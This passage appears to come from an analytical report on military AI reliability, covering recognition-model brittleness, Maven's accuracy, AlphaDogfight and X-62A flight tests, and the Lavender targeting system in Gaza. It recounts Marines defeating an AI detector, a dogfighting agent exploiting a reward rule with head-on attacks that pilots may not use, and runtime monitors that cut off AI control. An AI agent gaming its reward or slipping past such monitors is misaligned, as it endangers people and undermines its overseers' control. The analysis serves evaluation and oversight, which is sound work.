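Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator whom the article cites, similarly attributes such brittleness to developers having too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Makers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, but filming Russian or Chinese missiles from every side is much harder, so military developers increasingly add artificial images.

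The failure was a model error, and a test caught it before the program left the experimental stage. Simpson gave only a rough percentage for accuracy, without the number of images or a definition of "accurate". The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so their effects can't be separated.

### Changing one thing at a time

Shaya (2026) isolated the effect of viewing angle in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* The experiment used images of 40 types of civilian vehicle made with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and in any weather. The radar was pointed down at 15, 30, 45 or 60 degrees. Shaya trained networks on some of these angles and tested them on the others, always with 230 images per vehicle type.

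Networks trained at a single angle were right 83% to 89% of the time at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees, and 26% at 45 degrees. Guessing would give 2.5%. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, because each angle then had fewer images. Shaya did not test whether a much larger collection would help.

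In another experiment, Shaya trained networks on two simple landscapes and tested them on a factory area, a city and woodland. Some networks received whole images, others images with the vehicle blanked out, and others only a square around the vehicle.

| What the network received | Correct in the training scenes | Correct in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
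| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In the training scenes, a network could identify the vehicle three times out of four from the background alone, because certain vehicles appeared on certain patches of ground. That association caused errors in new scenes, where removing the background improved accuracy by 8 points, a small part of the 74 points lost. Networks that received little besides the vehicle also did badly in new places, so the background can't be the only reason for the drop.

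Researchers have known since 2004 or 2005 that target recognition software can identify a vehicle from the ground around it. The main public test for radar recognition, MSTAR, uses images of ten military vehicles, and good networks score about 99% on it. Shaya blanked out the middle of each image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and a network still scored 73%.

The most important result for a targeting staff is that filling in most of a reference library made recognition worse for the vehicle types still missing images. Shaya gave networks images of 30 vehicle types at two angles, and of another 10 types at only one. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, accuracy on the 10 incomplete types was 9%, compared with 22% when no type had images at the test angle. The networks labelled nearly 90% of images of the incomplete types as one of the 30 complete ones. If an army had many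 overhead pictures of ordinary lorries but none of a new launcher, its software could label the launcher a lorry. Shaya calls these errors confident, but the experiment recorded only which label each network chose, not how high it scored.

### Maven's published accuracy

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, because its drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. Maven's recognition models now also process satellite images. Their output goes into the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-assisted intelligence and targeting platform, built by the company Palantir.

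In 2024, Bloomberg published the best-known accuracy figures for Maven, which came from evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Air Force Times reported that Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

A rate of 60% could mean that 60% of the software's labels were right (its precision) or that it found 60% of the objects present (its recall). The difference matters because an analyst can reject a wrong label but will probably never look at a vehicle that the software missed. The comparison with analysts also doesn't settle whether Maven was worth using. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports a satellite company's estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images, so the realistic alternative to using flawed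 software on most of them is not examining them at all.

Earlier figures are even harder to interpret. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80% a week into the first combat trials, which began in the Middle East in December 2017. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time, and that special operators there found the first version useless and disconnected it. The two reports may well describe different models, places or definitions of accuracy. An early account on UAS Vision quotes Jack Shanahan, the general who oversaw Maven, as saying that a new location could be different just because it had more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals that had not appeared in the training videos.

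No newer accuracy figure appears to be public. In May 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which ran Maven's image recognition, told a conference that one targeting cell had cut its timelines from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025), but this is a gain in speed rather than accuracy. The NGA website describes Maven as working "with high accuracy" and CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since 2024, but neither gives an accuracy percentage for its recognition models. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) still called the 2024 results the latest public data in August 2026, months after the US military had used Maven in its war with Iran. They conclude that nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap between Maven and analysts has closed, widened or reversed.

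Better figures probably exist inside the government. According to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, the agency has set formal criteria for evaluating models and has accredited two of them, one from Maven. The 60% figure is an older result. The models have probably improved since, but it is unknown by how much, or whether they have improved in bad weather.

### Looking for failures in military images

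Researchers at TNO, the Dutch organisation whose tests on Ukrainian videos were mentioned earlier, have studied bad visibility more openly. For *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues collected about 50 public photographs of each of 18 types of military vehicle, including the T-72 and Leopard 2 tanks. They covered between 0% and 100% of each photograph, in steps of 5%, with artificial snow, rain, bars or blank areas. Then they tested versions of CLIP, a type of model that learns from internet pictures and their captions and can sort images by comparing them with written labels.

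Fine specks reduced accuracy more than large blank areas did. With about 80% of the image covered, one model's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points with vertical bars and by 60 with rain. Heat maps of another model may explain why. As the rain got heavier, the parts of the image that most influenced that model's answer shifted from the vehicle to the background.

The team also trained one model further on 16 photographs of each vehicle type. The last column below shows average accuracy across all levels of snow, which is the team's robustness score multiplied by accuracy on clear images.

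| Extra training on military vehicles | Clear images | Average over all snow levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 30% |
| Final layer only | 84.0% | 30% |
| Whole model | 93.3% | 42% |

Training only the final layer raised accuracy on clear images by 28 points but, on average, did not raise it in snow. When snow covered 30% of the image, that version was 43% accurate, compared with 49% for the model with no extra training. A buyer who tested only on clear images would have missed this. Retraining the whole model did improve accuracy in snow. The team describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but its robustness score measures how much of its clear-weather accuracy a model keeps. A model with higher clear-weather accuracy, such as the fully retrained one, can therefore score lower even if it is more accurate in snow. The snow consisted of grey dots added by a program,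 and the team ran each test once, so small differences mean little.

The researchers in that study decided in advance what might go wrong. Alblas and colleagues, also at TNO, tried a grouping method meant to avoid that guesswork. A second model converts each test image into a list of numbers, and similar images get similar lists. The method subtracts the average list for the type of vehicle in the image, which should leave mostly information about the surroundings, and groups the images by what remains. A language model then describes ten images from each group in five words. If a group had many errors and a clear description, such as "snow", the developers would know where the classifier is weak.

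This worked fairly well with photographs of dogs. The classifier was right 90% of the time overall but only 71% of the time in one small group, which the language model described as blurred, with cluttered backgrounds. With the vehicle images from Ukraine, the groups mostly matched the three source videos. The method isolated the worst video in a group of 57 images, where accuracy was 44%. But the description listed "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting" and not the obvious problem, poor picture quality. When the team pooled 2,197 images from three military collections, most of the 22 groups contained images from only one collection.

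The researchers suspect that military images show too little variety in surroundings, and that the second model's training data contains too few vehicles like these. If so, the shortage of varied pictures that makes recognition models fail also makes it harder to find where they fail.

### The Marines who were not detected

Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test in which Marines tried to avoid detection by an AI security camera. The account comes from Phil Root, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and Task & Purpose retells it in *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*.

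DARPA was developing a robot to detect people approaching a squad in a city. For six days, Marines walked around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, the developers challenged them to touch it without being detected. All eight Marines who tried succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, giggling loudly enough to be heard. Another stripped a fir tree and walked behind it.

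A human sentry would have noticed Marines giggling inside a box. The model missed them because it had learned to recognize people walking, and they didn't look like that. The Marines worked this out in about a day without technical knowledge of the software, although they had probably watched the training and so had a good idea of what it covered.

Eight people make a small sample, but a detector that caught even a third of such approaches would miss all eight only about 4% of the time if the approaches were independent. Some of the Marines moved in pairs, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. Scharre warned that the result did not reflect what AI could do by 2023, and a current detector trained on far more images of people might well catch a somersaulting Marine. Scharre's other point, that military opponents keep changing what they do, has held up better.

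### Retraining and extra sensors

Defenders say most of these faults can be repaired. Their best evidence comes from Ukraine. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says Maven's models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. American staff gathered more satellite images, pressed their suppliers for better algorithms and retrained the models overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The models then began to find vehicles. By May, Kraus writes, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing Ukraine possible targets with Maven's help, and on its busiest day it passed 267.

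This was a real recovery, and much faster than the Army's correction of Patriot after 2003. But the evidence is incomplete, because a count of targets doesn't show how many were identified correctly. The figures published two years later still put Maven's accuracy below 30% in bad weather. A column of tanks on an open road is also among the easiest targets to recognize. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, said in 2026 that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged, according to Air Force Times. He thinks it works well in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open.

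Before a military can retrain a model to recognize a new disguise, it has to notice the disguise. This takes time because analysts who check the model's detections will find false alarms, but usually not the vehicles it missed. If an enemy changes its camouflage every 30 days, and the military takes 10 days to notice, collect images, and retrain, test and distribute the model, the model is out of date a third of the time. If the enemy changes its camouflage every 10 days, the model is always out of date.

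*Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) offers the strongest defence of the technology. Pierson, a former director for analysis at the NGA, considers it mature and blames institutions for its slow adoption, but makes that claim for two particular jobs, spotting changes across wide areas and tracking objects. Targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, and there Pierson warns that models trained on fixed data can quickly become obsolete as enemies modify their equipment. Secrecy rules routinely keep developers from the images they need for retraining, and approval processes freeze models that ought to change. Pierson fairly regards these as institutional barriers, but they also lengthen the 10 days in the example.

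Larger models are a less certain remedy. Van Woerden and colleagues found that larger versions of the same design performed better in rain and snow. *SULAND v2* (2026), a test of landmine detectors, found no consistent benefit from larger models on unfamiliar ground. The detectors' ranking also changed there, so the one that did best on familiar images could be the wrong one to buy. Shaya found that a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more than one pretrained on ordinary photographs.

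Sensor fusion, which combines different kinds of sensor, makes hiding harder. Cardboard conceals a Marine from a camera but is nearly transparent to radar. *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes a system that finds drones with an ordinary and a thermal camera. When the researchers blurred the images from either camera, performance dropped only a little. The blur affected one camera at a time, but an enemy who knows about both will look for a cover that defeats both. If two sensors each miss 20% of vehicles independently, only 4% escape both. But if 15% of vehicles have a cover that defeats both sensors, the combined system misses at least 15%, however well each sensor detects the rest. Infrared images are also subject to distribution shifts. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*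 (2026) notes large differences between and within collections of infrared images taken from drones.

A simpler precaution is to recognise when a model is outside its range. Shaya proposes comparing the angle of each radar image with the angles in the library, and sending the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This works with the existing network and uses information that the radar already records. A similar rule would have flagged the Air Force's near-vertical images before anyone read the scores. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) examines a more general approach, software that monitors incoming aerial images for signs that they differ from the training data, and how quickly it can raise the alarm. Such monitoring should detect a change of season, which affects every image, but is less likely to detect a new disguise on a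 few vehicles. A check on the camera angle would not have helped against the Marines, who changed nothing about the camera.

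## Machine learning pilots in an F-16 test aircraft

Test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California have had better results with machine learning software that flies a fighter jet. Between December 2022 and September 2023, such software controlled a modified F-16 in a series of 21 test flights that ended with mock dogfights against a jet flown by a human. The tests did not damage the aircraft, which was still flying AI tests in 2026.

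The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme that began in 2019. Before testing software in a real jet, DARPA held a contest in simulation, and the winner relied on a tactic that American pilots are not allowed to use in training.

### Learning from a score

Developers use reinforcement learning to train a program, called an agent, to dogfight. They write a scoring rule, called the reward, and the agent learns by trial and error to score higher. They can't train it on labelled examples, as they would a model that recognizes pictures, because nobody could label the best stick movement for every moment of every possible fight.

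In a simulated dogfight, the agent receives a list of numbers, such as both aircraft's positions and speeds, and moves the controls. The simulator then works out where the aircraft go next and how much reward the agent has earned. At first the movements are close to random. Over tens of thousands of fights, the training program adjusts the agent's parameters to make well-rewarded movements more likely. It looks for

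$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

where $\pi$ is a policy (a way of choosing control movements from the numbers received), $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many fights, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Even when the discount factor $\gamma$ is close to 1, rewards a few seconds away can count for little in training. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's agent, which used a $\gamma$ of 0.99. The parts of the agent that steered the aircraft acted 50 times a second, so during their training a reward one second away counted for 61% of its value ($0.99^{50}$), and one five seconds away for only 8%.

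### The 2020 dogfights

Eight teams entered the AlphaDogfight Trials, which ended in August 2020. Pope and colleagues give the scoring rules. An agent did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone extending from the agent's nose, at a distance $d$ of between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

$$\frac{3000-d}{2500}$$

which rises from 0 at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet. An aircraft lost if it took too much damage or flew below 1,000 feet. The rules included no penalty for flying dangerously close to the other aircraft.

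The winning agent, from a small company called Heron Systems, began each fight by flying straight at its opponent and firing. According to the Center for Public Integrity, it sometimes veered away within 100 feet of a collision. It scored 213 kills against the other programs and lost 16 times. It then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, and the pilot never got a shot off. In training, American pilots normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or attack head-on. This is partly to prevent accidents, but attacking at very short range is also dangerous in combat, because the pilot may fly into the enemy's debris and wreck the engine.

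Heron's head-on attacks emerged from a simulation scoring rule that did not account for debris. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' account, calls these attacks key to Heron's success. An air force with cheap uncrewed aircraft might decide that the risk from debris is worth taking, but that decision is for commanders to make.

Lockheed's agent, which came second, shows how much one term in a reward can affect behaviour. Early in training, an agent so rarely gets a chance to shoot that it may never earn a reward, so developers add smaller rewards for useful intermediate steps. DeMay and colleagues warn that these often encourage behaviour nobody intended. Lockheed trained three steering policies and a fourth that switched between them. One earned rewards for getting behind its opponent. The other two earned rewards for pointing at the opponent from any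 direction, and both learned to attack head-on.

Lockheed lost the final to Heron 16–4. Its agent scored 7% more shots than Heron's, but from farther away, and it tended to break off inside 800 feet while Heron's kept attacking. Pope and colleagues suspect that a training shortcut caused this. They had given both aircraft ten times the normal health so that the agent would get more practice at shooting. This made the fights longer, and in a long fight a good position for the next pass is worth more than a quick kill. They had also left the opponent's remaining health out of the agent's inputs, so it could turn away even when one more hit would have won.

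The team also found that the same model's outputs differed by about one part in a million on different graphics chips. The model made 50 decisions a second, and the differences sometimes grew enough to turn a win into a loss. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places, but the problem matters for testing because copies of a model are only sure to behave identically if they run on matching hardware.

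The Center for Public Integrity reported that DARPA's acting deputy director said in a speech opening the final competition that the tools were ready for weapons designers to use. But the simulated fights were simpler than real combat. Each agent knew exactly where its opponent was, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the programme's manager said the AI had beaten a human "in this limited environment".

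### The X-62A flights

DARPA had planned to try the software on small drones next, but skipped that step because the Air Force Test Pilot School had a more suitable aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) says this saved a year or more. In December 2022 agents from four developers flew the X-62A against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons and a safety pilot aboard. The programme manager reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

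The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight, according to the Air Force account *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the flights took place between December 2022 and September 2023. The figure shows that the developers kept changing the software heavily throughout the tests, but not how often they retrained the models, because a model's parameters are not lines of code.

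In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls this the first such test in the air. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to nose-to-nose attacks. Kohler writes that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from a collision. The account doesn't include who won.

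The safety pilots could switch off the AI at any time, and Kohler says they never needed to during the dogfights. The Air Current reports that they also had an automatic backup, conventional software that monitors more than 200 limits on the aircraft's flight. When the X-62A gets close to a limit, the software disconnects the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and gives the safety pilot control. Engineers had proved this system in the late 1990s and did not change it when they upgraded the aircraft for AI. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said every AI test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally.

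Kohler's claim covers only the pilots' switch, and only the dogfights. The automatic system may have disconnected the AI on other occasions.

### Why the tests went well

The main reason, I think most engineers would agree, is that the protection did not depend on understanding the model.

Engineers can define safe flight as limits on quantities the aircraft measures, such as speed, altitude and g-force. The safety software checks those measurements and does not require an explanation of why the model moved the stick.

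A later project extended the idea. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software for the X-62A based on control barrier functions. In the simplest version, engineers define a quantity $h$ that is positive when the aircraft is safe, such as its height above a minimum altitude, and require

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.1 per second, an aircraft 2,000 feet above the minimum may descend at up to 200 feet per second, but one 100 feet above it may descend at only 10 feet per second. The X-62A software passed all 14 of its test points in September 2024, including some in which a pilot tried to break the limits. A human flew the aircraft in those tests, so they don't show how well the software would restrain an AI agent.

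Target recognition has no equivalent of the flight limits, because if engineers could write a rule that distinguished a missile launcher from a lorry, they wouldn't need a model to do it. An agent could stay within all 200 limits and still attack the wrong aircraft.

The people and the setting also helped. The Army had trained Patriot crews to trust their system, whereas DARPA measured trust by putting sensors on pilots in training jets to see how they reacted to an AI flying. The safety pilots were professional testers who knew the software was unproven and watched for failures. The opposing pilot was a colleague in the same test. The developers could compare each flight with the simulation, and they lost only some data if a manoeuvre was abandoned. In combat, an aircraft that disconnects its AI and steadies itself in front of an enemy becomes an easier target.

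Twenty-one flights are also too few to establish that a model is reliable, and the software kept changing over those flights. Even if it had stayed the same, a model with a 13% chance of failing on each flight would have about a one in twenty chance of completing all 21 without a failure.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, reports that the X-62A still lacked real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents, and missions other than air combat. The Air Force has since begun to add sensors. Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reports that an agent used a live infrared sensor to find a T-38 jet in 27 interceptions over eight flights. The Aviationist (2026) describes another project, in which test pilot students helped Lockheed train an agent to evade missiles.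 They also tried out software that monitors whether an agent behaves in the air as it did in simulation.

Such monitoring is useful because simulations leave things out. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small interceptor drone whose first real flights went badly. The researchers couldn't tell whether the learned controller or the vision system was at fault, so they replaced the real target with a virtual one. The controller could then reach it, but in three of six flights at a stationary virtual target, the drone flew through the target, then turned violently to find it again. Every training run had ended when the drone reached the target, so the controller had never learned what to do afterwards.

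By July 2026 agents were also flying an ordinary F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, again with a pilot aboard who could switch them off. DARPA's programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in the confusion of modern warfare (DARPA, 2026).

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force plans to use some of this work in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will fly alongside fighters with human pilots. The first two models are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the planned fleet has grown.

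On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from a company airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. OECD's *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, called it an AI malfunction. The maker, General Atomics, later gave a different cause in *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), saying the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

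That sounds like an ordinary software fault, or possibly bad data if someone had entered the wrong weight. Nothing in the company's statement suggests that a learned model was responsible. The usual process for handling such faults seems to have worked. Investigators found a cause, engineers changed the software, the Air Force and the company reviewed the change together, and the company announced the return to flight 45 days after the crash. An error in a learned model might have taken longer to find and correct. Nobody was aboard the YFQ-42A to take over, as the safety pilots on the X-62A could.

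Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* reports that the Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft in June 2026, while the competition to supply their autonomy software continued. The Air Force had still not chosen a supplier in late September, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*. Buying the aircraft and software separately makes poor software easier to replace, but each new combination needs testing, and the Pentagon has cut its independent testing office.

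In October an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A drone in flight with broad commands, which the drone's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or any details of the software. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the flying a learned model did. A pilot busy fighting in another aircraft is a much weaker check on the AI than a safety pilot whose only job is to watch it.

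### Too few training scenarios

A pilot who commands several uncrewed aircraft may want software to help assign their tasks. Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026), in *Brittle by Design?*, tested how well reinforcement learning does a similar job when conditions change. In their simulation of wildfire fighting, an agent chose a tactic for each of ten aircraft every ten minutes. They trained one agent on fires in Palisades, California, and another on fires in a harder setting in the Pyrenees. They then compared both agents with a fixed set of rules and a program that chose tactics at random, using 1,000 new fires in each place.

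| Share of fires contained | Palisades | Pyrenees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on Palisades | 98.1% | 6.2% |
| Agent trained on the Pyrenees | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| Fixed rules | 87.4% | 7.5% |
| Random tactics | 87.9% | 5.5% |

The agent trained in Palisades looked excellent there, but in the Pyrenees it did about as well as random choice. The aircraft and the available tactics were the same in both places. The researchers think that even random tactics usually worked in Palisades, so training gave the agent little incentive to learn better ones.

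Varying the training fires within one place also mattered. Another agent trained on a single Pyrenees fire that always started at the same point. On a scale from −1 to 1, it scored 0.93 on that fire. When the starting point varied, it scored −0.07, while the agent trained on varied fires scored 0.02. Anyone choosing between the two by their training results would have picked the agent that did worse on varied fires.

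Training on both places at once largely solved the problem. With the same total number of training runs, the combined agent matched each specialist in the place where that specialist had trained, and had the highest average score on a Greek island that none of the agents had trained on. That is encouraging for the Air Force, which can simulate many fights. But the agents had perfect information about the wildfire, and a wildfire doesn't study its opponents as an enemy can. A simulation of air combat also has to include the enemy's tactics, and developers can include only those they know or can imagine.

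Agents that trained on Palisades first and then the Pyrenees did slightly worse overall than the one that trained on both together, possibly because the later training overwrote some of what they had learned. If the same happens with combat software, developers who retrain an agent against a new enemy tactic will need to keep the old tactics in the training set and retest the agent against them.

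## The Lavender targeting database in Gaza

During the war that began with the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence has used Lavender, a system that estimates whether a person in Gaza belongs to an armed group. Lavender is hard to judge because its developers may never find out whether an estimate was right, whereas developers can see who won a simulated dogfight.

### What the officers said

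Most public claims about Lavender come from one article, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), which the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published on 3 April 2024. Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said the software rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant in Hamas or the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that at its peak it flagged about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.

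In earlier wars, the officers said, Israel bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after a long check of each man's identity and address. After 7 October the army decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing at home. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had flagged, and judged about 90% of the flags correct. The army then let officers act on the software's output without examining the intelligence behind it. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that it was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings.

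Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a flagged man entered his family's home. Aircraft then struck the house, often with unguided bombs because the army did not want to use expensive ones on junior militants. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each of these men.

The military also has a system called Habsora, or the Gospel, which suggests buildings to strike. In December 2023 the military said the Gospel helped to identify enemy fighters quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). A third tool, Fire Factory, speeds up the planning of air strikes. IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona, says Fire Factory was first used in combat in 2021.

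### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the officers' account. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024, updated October 2026) describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. Under IDF rules, a Lavender entry cannot be the sole basis for making someone a target. An analyst must examine the evidence, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and a commander then decides whether to strike. In JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*, an unnamed military source adds that legal advisers review the intelligence and the plan.

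| Claim in the 2024 article | Who made it | The military's position |
|---|---|---|
| 37,000 people flagged | Four officers | Denies that a kill list existed |
| About 10% of flags wrong | Officers describing an internal check | Gives no error rate |
| About 20 seconds per review | One officer | An analyst must examine every target independently |
| 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior militant | Two officers | Never authorised fixed numbers |

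The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the IDF mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did early in the war. A database can also contain a score. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described software that compares people with known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the colonel said, adding that people make the final decisions. The lecture apparently didn't name Lavender, but it is evidence from a serving commander that Israel ranks people this way. The figures in the table are based on anonymous testimony.

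The documentary *NAZA*, released in September 2026, added testimony from 24 anonymous soldiers. Its title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. The directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), write in *‘NAZA’* that they had already published some of the testimony as articles, so the 24 may include some of the six officers from 2024, and the film is not fully independent confirmation. The IDF replied that nobody could verify who the soldiers were or what they had done.

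The Guardian, which produced the film, said it had also used leaked classified documents and spoken to more than 100 sources. The IDF argued that the soldiers had seen only the early stages of targeting. The Guardian denied this and said some had taken part in final authorisation.

The IDF's detailed rebuttal in October gave more information than its first reply. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026) reports that the military uses numerical thresholds for expected civilian deaths. The IDF said these determine when a more senior commander must approve a strike, and that the film wrongly presented them as permission to kill a fixed number of people. It called the thresholds "much lower" than the 200 deaths the film gave for senior commanders, but disclosed neither the thresholds nor an accuracy figure for Lavender.

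### Scoring people

An intelligence service has files on some confirmed militants but no comparable list of confirmed civilians. Everyone else is unlabelled, including militants it has not yet identified. A model that recognises tanks, by contrast, trains on both pictures with tanks and pictures without them. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), a lawyer and a computer scientist interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, say that Lavender handles the missing civilian labels with positive-unlabelled learning, which searches for features that distinguish the known militants from the rest of the population. Their account of the system relies on press reports, but the method fits what the officers described.

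The model compares characteristics called features. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. The book's examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. But one officer told Abraham that people in Gaza change phones all the time in wartime, or give them to relatives and friends. Civilians who flee bombing also change address. If Lavender used features like these, the war would have caused a distribution shift, making civilians look more like the militants in the training data.

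A model trained this way estimates the chance that someone with features $x$ is already in the files. If the known members are typical of all members, then

$$\Pr(\text{in files}\mid x)=c\,\Pr(\text{member}\mid x)$$

where $c$ is the share of all members that the files contain. If the files contain one member in ten, someone with a 50% chance of being a member has only a 5% chance of being in them. The model can still rank people correctly, but nobody can turn its output into a probability without estimating $c$. A rating of 80 therefore need not mean an 80% chance of membership.

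The known members may not have been typical, either. The army wanted Lavender to find junior militants, but a senior officer said that Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war.

### Base rates and the threshold

The base-rate problem that affected Patriot's missile alarms also applies to lists of people. In an example with invented numbers, 30,000 of 1.1 million adults belong to an armed group. A model that correctly flags 90% of the members flags 27,000 people. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 1,070,000 adults, that adds 10,700 people, so about 28% of the people flagged are not members.

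The result also depends on the threshold, the score above which the software flags someone. For example, a higher threshold might flag 60% of members and 0.1% of everyone else, while a lower one might flag 95% of members and 3% of everyone else.

| Threshold (invented numbers) | Members flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18,000 | 1,070 | 6% |
| Middle | 27,000 | 10,700 | 28% |
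| Low | 28,500 | 32,100 | 53% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 22,900 people to the list, of whom only 1,500 are members. About 93% of the new flags are wrong, a far higher error rate than for the whole list, because the software has already found most of the members at the middle threshold.

According to a senior officer who described the army's use of Lavender, the army lowered the threshold for attack on days when it ran out of targets, under constant pressure from above to find more. The officer also said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

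The 28% is an invented figure, not an estimate of Lavender's error rate. The officers' figure of 10% came from a sample of people the system had flagged, so it already reflects the base rate. If that rate held for all 37,000 people flagged, about 3,700 of them would have been flagged wrongly. But a sample taken at one threshold can't show how many flags are wrong at a lower one.

### Why the error rate is hard to learn

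Checking a flag means deciding whether the person is a militant, and the officers were not sure who counted as one. One officer asked whether the term should cover someone who helps Hamas without being paid, or someone who has left the group. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples included civil defence workers. Including them makes a model more likely to flag other people with similar phone use.

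Loose labels can also distort the accuracy check. Abraham describes the 90% in one place as the share affiliated with Hamas and in another as the share belonging to its military wing. Affiliation is a much broader category, because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police and civil servants. If the staff counted civil defence workers as correctly flagged, more than 10% of the people flagged were not fighters.

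Some of the mistakes the officers described came from bad data. Lavender sometimes flagged people who had the same name and nickname as a militant, or a phone that had once belonged to one. An analyst who relied on the same phone records might well confirm the mistake. Human Rights Watch (2024) also found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations.

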